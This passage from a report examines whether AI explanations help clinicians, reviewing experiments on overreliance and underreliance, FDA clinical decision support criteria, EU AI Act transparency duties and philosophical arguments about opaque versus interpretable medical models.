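Nicolson's team asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 scans in each of three stages. The participants worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and also saw an explanation in the third. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The last improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

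Individual results varied widely around this average. With explanations, two participants' errors fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6 days, and four of the ten did worse. The researchers could not use age, experience or earlier opinions about AI to predict who would benefit. But participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved.

Doctors' impressions of an explanation are not always a good guide to whether it affects their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Suggestions from an AI system strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple list of important inputs did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations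 changed their prescriptions.

In the fetal age experiment, participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly with the explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

In the third stage, these clinicians ignored good advice (underreliance) about twice as often as they followed bad advice (overreliance). One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and that person's error rose by 4.4 days. The task was also unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye.

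### Reasons in words

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

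| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

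The second column counts only the first diagnosis on the list, and the last column covers advice in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

Spitzer's team concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. These percentages are also based on very few patients, since GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 in the step-by-step format.

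Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. The researchers tried to separate this from the effect of the format itself. The step-by-step group still did best after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But among patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the patients for whom the format mattered most, so it may understate the benefit.

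The radiologists also probably did not check the reasoning. In the step-by-step group, they followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% when the explanation was wrong. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mainly by their own knowledge.

### Laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease. In the first, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The network was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

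| Shown with the network's prediction | All photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Reasons written by a language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons caused the most overreliance, but they still raised average accuracy the most because the network was usually right. If it had been right on only half of the photographs and the effects had stayed the same, written reasons would have lowered average accuracy by about 4 points, and the prediction alone would have lowered it by 3. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Ghassemi, who worked on the study, also attributes the overall gain to the quality of the model.

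Laypeople were especially likely to trust the language model over a heat map or similar photographs when the explanations were of low quality, as rated by three dermatologists. The network predicted melanoma for one harmless but irregular mole, and the language model generated a supporting explanation that the mole's two halves did not match. The explanation sounded sensible and cited a real sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little chance of noticing the mistake.

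In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors tried to name the disease in photographs covering 34 conditions. Only 11.5% of their first answers were correct without help, and the network's advice raised this by more than 20 points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with written reasons, though the difference could be due to chance. When the network was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures.

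Xu's team concludes that medical expertise protected the doctors from the network's errors. This may be partly true, but the doctors' accuracy was also too low to fall much. Switching from their own wrong diagnosis to the network's wrong diagnosis didn't change their score. The laypeople started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

The researchers compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of people who were never right when the network was wrong was about 7 percentage points higher among students. This supports their view that expertise helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, says that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. However, the share of people who were never right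 is a rough measure, because a doctor who ignored the network and got 11.5% of photographs right would have a 78% chance of getting two given photographs wrong, and could look like someone who had copied the network's errors.

Written reasons did help the doctors match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any advice. This could help patients even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague.

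Among doctors who got written reasons, seeing the network's advice before giving an answer raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the network was right. Xu's team therefore recommends that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which fits the apartment experiment in which people estimated the prices beforehand. But Spitzer's team cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors saw them before forming any ideas themselves. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

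### Liking an explanation

Many studies measure what clinicians think of explanations, not whether explanations improve their decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made dermatologists trust the system more and feel more confident in their diagnoses than they did with conventional AI. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes interviews with staff who treat heart disease. Most strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One clinician admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation, but people can find a chart intuitive and still misread it.

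*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw a system's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP values or no explanation. Clinicians who trusted the system more also accepted more of its advice. But accepting advice improves a decision only if the advice is right, and the same explanation could also make clinicians accept bad advice more readily.

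*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found better decisions, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. Anything that makes people follow correct advice, including blind trust, will raise their accuracy, so the result cannot show whether explanations help people reject incorrect advice.

Clinicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that charts a patient's risk over time and lets doctors explore the inputs behind it. The 16 clinicians in the study reported less mental effort and more confidence with the system, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior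 ones used the system mainly to organise their own analysis. Less effort is a benefit on a busy ward, but extra confidence without better accuracy is a concern because a doctor who feels sure may not seek a second opinion.

### Do these results apply to readable formulas?

A formula cannot misdescribe its own calculation, which gives it a clear advantage over the explanations in these experiments. But those explanations often failed for other reasons. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment showed the fault, yet clinicians still made worse diagnoses. The apartment model's coefficients were accurate, and people who saw them were worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In both cases people had the information they needed and did not use it. This could happen just as easily with a formula on a hospital screen.

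A formula might still do better than a heat map, because it names its inputs. A term such as "low bone density: +1.2" in a pneumonia formula would look odd to most doctors, while a coloured patch over the ribs could mean several things. A formula also stays the same from patient to patient, so staff can learn it. In a pilot for one of the apartment experiments, people who used the clear two-input model began to estimate prices close to its predictions before they saw them, probably because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot. Most of the experiments gave people a few dozen cases at most, whereas a nurse may use MEWS for years. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some staff would need substantial time to understand a model and come to trust it.

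Clinicians who learn a formula also learn its mistakes. A nurse who had learned Brush's copy of CART might come to think of 22 breaths a minute as an emergency in itself, and would then be less likely to question the warning.

The model in Nicolson's experiment falls between a readable formula and an opaque model. It is a network designed to be interpretable, and it estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of the scan with parts of scans from its training data. The explanation showed participants four of these comparisons, which on average accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning, but the average benefit was still too small to distinguish from chance. Participants could not check how the network determined that two parts were similar, so it was much less readable than a formula.

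*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compares post-hoc explanations with a readable model more directly. Ten clinicians rated two post-hoc methods and a Bayesian network, which links its inputs in a diagram of probabilities, as aids for deciding whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. These ratings are opinions, which are a poor substitute for measuring how often clinicians catch a mistake.

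Like post-hoc explanations, readability may help most before a model is used on the ward. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team could see how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, so they could invent an apartment it would misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants who saw the same coefficient while pricing one apartment after another mostly failed to use it. A hospital could therefore benefit from a readable formula if a few people spent a day looking for patients it would get wrong, even if the nurses who used it never read it.

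Researchers could quite easily test whether nurses and doctors would also benefit from seeing the formula. They could give two groups of clinicians the same predictions, show only one group the formula behind them, and include some patients for whom the formula is wrong. Brush's copy of CART would suit this well, because its mistakes are easy to find.

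## How much does interpretability count in letting a model into clinical use?

Readability seems to help most when regulators and hospitals examine a model, before nurses and doctors use it. In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of the advice. The FDA doesn't interpret this condition as exempting short formulas and regulating random forests, even though nobody can review a forest as they would a short formula.

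### Four criteria for an exemption

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency re-issued on 29 January 2026, explains the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it tells companies which products the agency intends to regulate. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors, such as heart tracings.
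2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the inputs. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information and a continuous heart tracing as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between the two. Routine vital signs from separate visits and daily blood tests generally pass, but the agency treats hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern. Accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, must also support each input's relevance to patient care.

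Criterion 3 is awkward for prediction models because most of them produce a single number. The FDA regards a list of options as support for a clinician's judgement, but a specific diagnosis or instruction as a directive. Under a policy announced in January 2026, software that gives only one output still counts as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An FDA official confirmed at an online meeting for companies that March that the policy covers software with a single risk score, where giving one is clinically appropriate (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

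The guidance includes examples in which a small change to the software alters the outcome:

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce | One appropriate output and no urgency |
| The same, but for events in the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device | Too little time to review the advice |
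| The same as the first, but also uses gene variants with no established relevance | Regulates as a device | Unsuitable inputs |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce | Helps with planning before the operation |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response | Regulates as a device | Urgent decision |

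None of these distinctions depends on the form of the calculation. The first cardiovascular model could be a six-term formula or 500 boosted trees, as long as its maker could meet criterion 4.

### What the clinician needs to know

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the maker tell the clinician, in plain language:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
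- how the maker developed the method, which could include its logic
- which patients the data came from, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients are similar
- how well the software did in clinical studies, and for which groups its performance is untested or variable
- what is missing or unexpected in the current patient's data.

The FDA recommends this description for all software, regardless of its complexity or whether it is proprietary. Its examples of methods range from expert panels to machine learning. A company may take a different approach if that also allows independent review. At the March meeting, an official said that even software built on a large language model may meet the criterion. The "basis" of a recommendation is therefore mainly the evidence behind it and how that evidence applies to the patient, and a clinician doesn't have to be able to repeat the calculation.

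A readable model still has an advantage, because the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and other parts of the patient's record. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the labelling describes the program's purpose, users and outputs. But the program fails criterion 4 for three reasons. The maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs. It also doesn't give enough detail about the data, such as the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity, or say whether the development and validation patients were separate. And the clinician can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

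Publishing a formula would show the inputs and the influential variables, but it wouldn't supply the missing details about the data. The maker of a random forest could publish a list of inputs and add SHAP values for each patient. The FDA doesn't specify whether such a post-hoc explanation is enough. The explanation could look complete and still mislead a doctor about the effect of removing one risk factor.

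Urgent advice fails criterion 4 because people may rely on it too much, which the FDA calls automation bias. The term also covers failing to act because the computer gave no prompt. The FDA considers both errors more likely in an emergency, when people have too little time to weigh other information. A good description of the software doesn't solve this problem if they have no time to read it.

### The hypertension formula

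La Cava and colleagues' formula for resistant hypertension would probably avoid regulation, or at least enforcement, in the United States. Blood pressure readings from separate visits do not count as a pattern, and a doctor can take days to decide whether to test for a hormone disorder. The formula gives a single answer, which the January policy allows if only one answer is clinically appropriate. A company could also present the result as a list of possible next steps, which criterion 3 permits.

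Some of the inputs may not meet the FDA's expectation that they have accepted relevance and a meaning that clinicians understand. Average systolic pressure easily qualifies, but the number of times a patient's notes mention hypertension and the yearly variation in visits while on two drugs may not. Symbolic regression is attractive partly because it can find unfamiliar predictors, but each one makes the exemption harder to justify. The calcium item is easier to defend because it has plausible medical explanations.

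Publishing the six coefficients would leave out much of the information on the FDA's list. The maker would also have to describe the patients whose data were used to build the formula, the chart review that supplied the diagnoses, the share of cases the formula missed in testing, and how the software handles a missing calcium result.

The random forest that La Cava and colleagues trained on the same records could qualify too, because it uses the same kinds of data for the same non-urgent decision. But its maker would have to identify up to 331 inputs and explain why they are relevant, while following the FDA's advice not to overload the reader. The maker would also need some way to show which inputs mattered for each patient. Readability therefore makes criterion 4 easier to meet, but the FDA doesn't require a model to be readable.

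### A formula that warns of sudden deterioration

If a hospital's software used Brush's copy of MEWS to page a doctor whenever a patient reached high risk, the FDA would very probably treat the software as a device, even though the formula is much shorter than a forest. One of the agency's examples is software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician. That software fails all four criteria. Software that uses ordinary medical records to detect sepsis or stroke and sound an alarm fails criteria 3 and 4.

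Software for urgent decisions can count as a medical device even if its calculation is simple. In another of the FDA's examples, a program applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a patient with a suspected stroke and identifies whether the doctor should start a particular drug. The algorithm could be as short as MEWS, but the program would still be a device because it gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision.

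A company might object that a nurse has time to review a MEWS total, since checking it takes under a minute. The FDA leaves some room for this argument. At the March meeting, an official said that use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device, that some alerts may be exempt, and that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails criterion 4. But the professional must have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation, which includes the data and the validation studies. A nurse who confirms that the points add up to 4 still doesn't know how often a score of 4 is a false alarm.

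The guidance covers only software, so it doesn't apply to a nurse who adds up MEWS points from a printed table. A program that added the same points and sounded an alarm would probably count as a device. The calculation is equally readable in both cases, but staff who wait for an alarm may stop looking for the signs on their own.

### Opaque models on the market

A model classed as a device can still be used in hospitals. Under criterion 1, any software that analyses a scan is a device, so the deep networks that read X-rays and retinal photographs reach patients as regulated devices. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters in radiology. A short formula that analysed a heart tracing would also be regulated as a device.

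Most of the companies on the list used the 510(k) procedure, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This usually doesn't involve a trial of whether patients do better. Some companies have supplied stronger evidence. The maker of IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease, tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. In 2018, the FDA authorised the system to give a result without a specialist's interpretation. The agency could judge it on trial results like these, although no doctor could follow the networks' calculation.

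### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, a medical device that uses AI must comply with both the medical device laws and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if the device laws require an independent body to assess it, as they do for the vast majority of such devices, including decision-support software.

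The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the technologies that independent assessors may need to be competent in. The list includes symbolic AI and systems based on search and optimisation, as well as machine learning. A company therefore couldn't assume that an evolved formula falls outside the Act just because people can read it. The hypertension formula might avoid enforcement in the United States but still be classed as high-risk in Europe.

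Three articles of the Act cover what people can learn about a system. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

| Article | Main duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Provider |
| 14 | Make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer |
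| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Deployer |

The EU's AI Act says that a hospital must be able to "interpret" a system's output, but this probably does not mean that the hospital must be able to follow the calculation. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider's instructions to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the circumstances that could make it less accurate. The instructions must cover the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". The provider of a boosted-tree model could probably comply by stating how closely its predicted risks match what happens to patients, and for which patients they are unreliable. But the Act also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and authorities could decide that some medical uses need more than this.

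The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This wording leaves room for opaque models with post-hoc explanations. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This awareness may not achieve much by itself, since clinicians in experiments followed a biased model even when heat maps revealed its fault.

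Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, patients can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to disclose the calculation. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which doesn't include medical devices as such.

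The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include triaging emergency patients, which means helping to decide whom staff treat first. If a hospital used a formula to put a patient near the back of the queue, it could show the patient which findings had earned points. With a random forest, it would have to describe the main reasons in some other way. Osborne Clarke also notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk, so a triage module could affect the status of a much larger product.

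Patients assessed with the hypertension formula would probably not have this right. The European Commission's examples for another part of Annex III, on access to public services, exclude systems that only identify people who need preventive care. The exclusion ends if anyone uses the output to prioritise or exclude patients. Using the formula to ration scarce hormone tests at a public hospital might therefore fall under Annex III. Even then, Article 86 applies only where no other European law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, interprets this to mean that the right to an explanation under EU data protection law takes priority.

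### Later deadlines

Articles 13 and 14 don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to do so from 2 August 2027, but the European Union moved the date to 2 August 2028 in an amendment published on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, the new date is 2 December 2027.

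Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a patient could use the right before then.

Many opaque models could avoid the new duties for years. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes the design. It can also keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may matter for public hospitals.

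The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. Medical technology companies campaigned for a single set of rules, and the Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with far fewer direct duties. The final amendment kept devices in their original part, but it allows the European Commission to limit duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

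According to Taylor Wessing, a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further, making the device laws the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee has largely kept this proposal.

### What hospitals adopt

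Hospitals decide for themselves whether to use a model that the law allows. The spread of both versions of Epic's sepsis model, one secret and the other built from boosted trees, suggests that many hospitals have not treated readability as essential. A hospital that already has Epic's records software doesn't need to connect a separate product, which probably mattered more to many buyers than the form of the model.

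A careful hospital committee could start with the FDA's list but would also need results from its own patients. Epic's second version needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, which nobody could have learned by reading the model. Readability would help more with finding individual mistakes, such as the false warnings from Brush's copy of CART.

Staff may care more about whether a model is easy to use at the bedside, which is the argument for checklists like AgentScore's. That argument is strong on a ward without suitable software, but weaker where the records system does the calculation automatically.

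### A learned score in practice

2HELPS2B, a readable score that a computer learned from data, is used in hospitals. It estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure during electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Seriously ill patients can have seizures without visible movements, so staff may miss them without EEG. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and hospitals can't monitor every patient for days.

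Struck, Ustun and colleagues, a team that included Rudin, published the score in *JAMA Neurology* in 2017. They used 5,427 monitoring sessions from three institutions. They didn't evolve a formula. Their program searched for the best table with only a few items and small whole-number points. A patient gets 2 points for brief bursts of rhythmic discharges and 1 point for each of five other findings:

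- an earlier seizure
- isolated epileptic discharges
- certain repeating patterns that arise on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently
- any repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second
- extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern.

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | Over 95% |

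A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges, for example, has 2 points and a 27% risk. The score had an AUROC of 0.82. In a later validation study, the team concluded that about an hour of EEG is enough for most patients with no points, so staff can move the equipment to someone at higher risk. The developers credit the score with shortening monitoring and making it available to more patients. These benefits matter to a hospital with few machines, but they don't show that patients recover better or that hospitals would have rejected an equally accurate opaque model.

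The score is readable partly because a neurologist first does the difficult work of finding the patterns in the tracing. Who finds the patterns would also matter to the FDA. Software that added up the findings in a neurologist's report would be working with medical information, as it would with a clinician's written report on a heart tracing, but it would fail criterion 1 if it found the patterns itself, even if it then used the same table of points.

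Evolved formulas have not progressed as far. La Cava, Aldeia, Deng, and Wilstrup and Cave all tested theirs on existing patient data, and none described a hospital using one in routine care. Before the hypertension formula could enter routine care, someone would have to test it in another health system, connect it to the records there, and count how many more cases of the hormone disorder doctors find when they use it. That work is probably a bigger obstacle than American device law.

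## Should a well-tested opaque model be allowed to guide care?

American and European rules allow hospitals to use opaque models that have tested well. Philosophers disagree about whether hospitals should use them, especially when the readable alternative is less accurate.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, traces the case for opaque models to the philosopher Alex John London, who set it out in 2019. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

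1. People expect experts to explain their recommendations. A structural engineer can do this because engineers understand most of what makes a bridge stand or fall.
2. Doctors often can't, because knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood.
3. Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
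4. In medicine, careful tests of results are therefore better evidence than explanations.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more people for needless tests.
6. Nobody should therefore prefer simple models across the board without evidence of benefits that make up for this harm.

London called such a blanket preference a "lethal prejudice". The argument doesn't favour an opaque model over an equally accurate readable one, because the fifth step applies only if the readable model is less accurate.

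The comparison with aspirin also leaves out that people can check a readable formula's calculation. By doing so, a reader can discover that Brush's copy of CART slightly lowers the predicted risk as oxygen falls. But a readable formula doesn't explain why patients fall ill, just as nobody knew why aspirin worked. London doubted that following a model's steps would improve reliability enough to justify a loss of accuracy, and warned that readable models make it easy to mistake associations for causes.

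Like Caruana, London thought the pneumonia networks accurately predicted deaths under usual care but were the wrong tool for deciding who needs that care. He therefore wanted regulators to limit each model to the tasks researchers have tested it for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

This is sensible, but someone still has to notice that a model doesn't suit its task. Tests on past records would not have revealed the asthma problem, which the researchers on the original project found by reading a rule. London also wanted trials that compare a model with usual care before hospitals adopt it. Such a trial might have exposed the problem, but only after hospitals had sent some patients with asthma home based on the model's predictions.

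### Trusting a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general account of when doctors may trust a model they can't follow. They begin with a problem for post-hoc explanation, in which a second program explains the model. Doctors need a reason to believe that the explanation is correct, but they usually can't follow the second program either, so they still have to decide whether to trust a program they can't follow.

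Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could then trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable program without being able to follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable:

- comparisons of its output with known solutions and with real data
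- checks on whether its results depend on arbitrary choices in how developers built it
- its record of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. They say their account doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Their objection to explanatory programs doesn't apply to a model like MEWS, because a nurse reads the model itself. They ask whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but FEAT's discovery of the calcium item suggests it needn't.

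They also argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a prediction without being justified in acting on it. Their example is a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first.

Suppose the model reliably gives each of 100 babies a 20% risk. Treating all of them would give about 80 babies antibiotics they didn't need, while waiting would delay treatment for about 20. If p is the risk, treating immediately does less harm when:

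p × harm of a delay > (1 − p) × harm of needless antibiotics

At 20%, this means that a delay must do more than four times as much harm as needless treatment. To decide whether it does, a doctor needs evidence about sepsis and antibiotics, and a judgement about how bad each outcome is. The doctor can't work this out from the model's accuracy or the form of its calculation.

### What a good test can miss

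Grote's first objection to London is that test results may carry over less well for models than for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another nearby, but a model may not if the second hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Grote cites a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many photographs impossible to grade.

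Networks can also do well in tests for bad reasons. Grote describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a network could pass a test on similar X-rays and fail where staff position patients differently.

This shows that one good test isn't enough. London accepted this, and wanted developers to test models on several datasets, find the conditions in which they become inaccurate, and keep checking them after hospitals adopt them. Readable models need the same checks, as the Mayo equation's poor results in Chinese patients show. Readability can help people guess where a model will fail, but they still have to test those guesses.

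A model with good average accuracy can also perform poorly for some patients. Suppose a model is right for 855 of 900 patients with common forms of a disease and 45 of 100 with a rare form. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for the rare form is 45%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Researchers can discover this by testing the groups separately, but only if they think of the right groups and have enough patients in each. A doctor can sometimes spot such a problem in a readable model, as with the FEAT formula's false alarms in patients with heart failure.

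Grote also objects that London leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model. Computational reliabilism gives them more to do but sets no clear standard for reliability. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system partly by comparison with an unreliable one. Grote points out that a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could then count as reliable. Durán and Jongsma also don't say how many hospitals should test a model or how accurate it must be.

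### Grote's case for models designed to be interpretable

Grote considers opacity a problem when it interferes with a particular purpose. In medicine, the two main purposes are making sure a model works beyond its training data and helping doctors make good decisions with models. Grote thinks models designed to be interpretable are the most promising way to achieve both. The strong version of this approach uses simple models, such as regressions and small trees, while the moderate version builds readable parts into a deep network.

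Grote's main example of the moderate version is a network by Barnett and colleagues that assesses lumps on mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images. The network learned typical examples from these images and compares new lumps with those examples, so a doctor can see which ones it used. Its AUROC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that nobody knows how it compares with an ordinary network, or whether it reduces mistakes when doctors use it. The similar network for estimating fetal age brought no clear benefit in Nicolson's experiment.

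Grote concedes that heat maps can expose glaring shortcuts and may help students learn where to look. He agrees with London that researchers should measure whether patients do better, and with Durán and Jongsma that models should be validated and checked for robustness. He grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, since larger and more varied training data could also make it work there. He also accepts that simple models probably can't replace a deep network that performs extremely well, and that future networks could outperform interpretable models.

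If a choice is unavoidable, Grote prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that works very well in some conditions and terribly in others. Most doctors would probably agree, but readable models aren't always steadier. The results of La Cava and colleagues' test on new primary care practices only weakly favoured the formulas.

The evidence for better joint decisions is even weaker. Grote cites the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team to show that explanations can overload people. But the model in those experiments was readable, so the results also count against Grote's preferred approach.

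### Rudin's rule

Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to show that no such model exists, and Rudin suggested treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as a form of false advertising.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A computer found a set of three rules with a similar error rate on data from one county in Florida. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A form with fewer inputs is also less likely to contain a typing error. If staff enter 1% of inputs wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3%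 of forms with three inputs.

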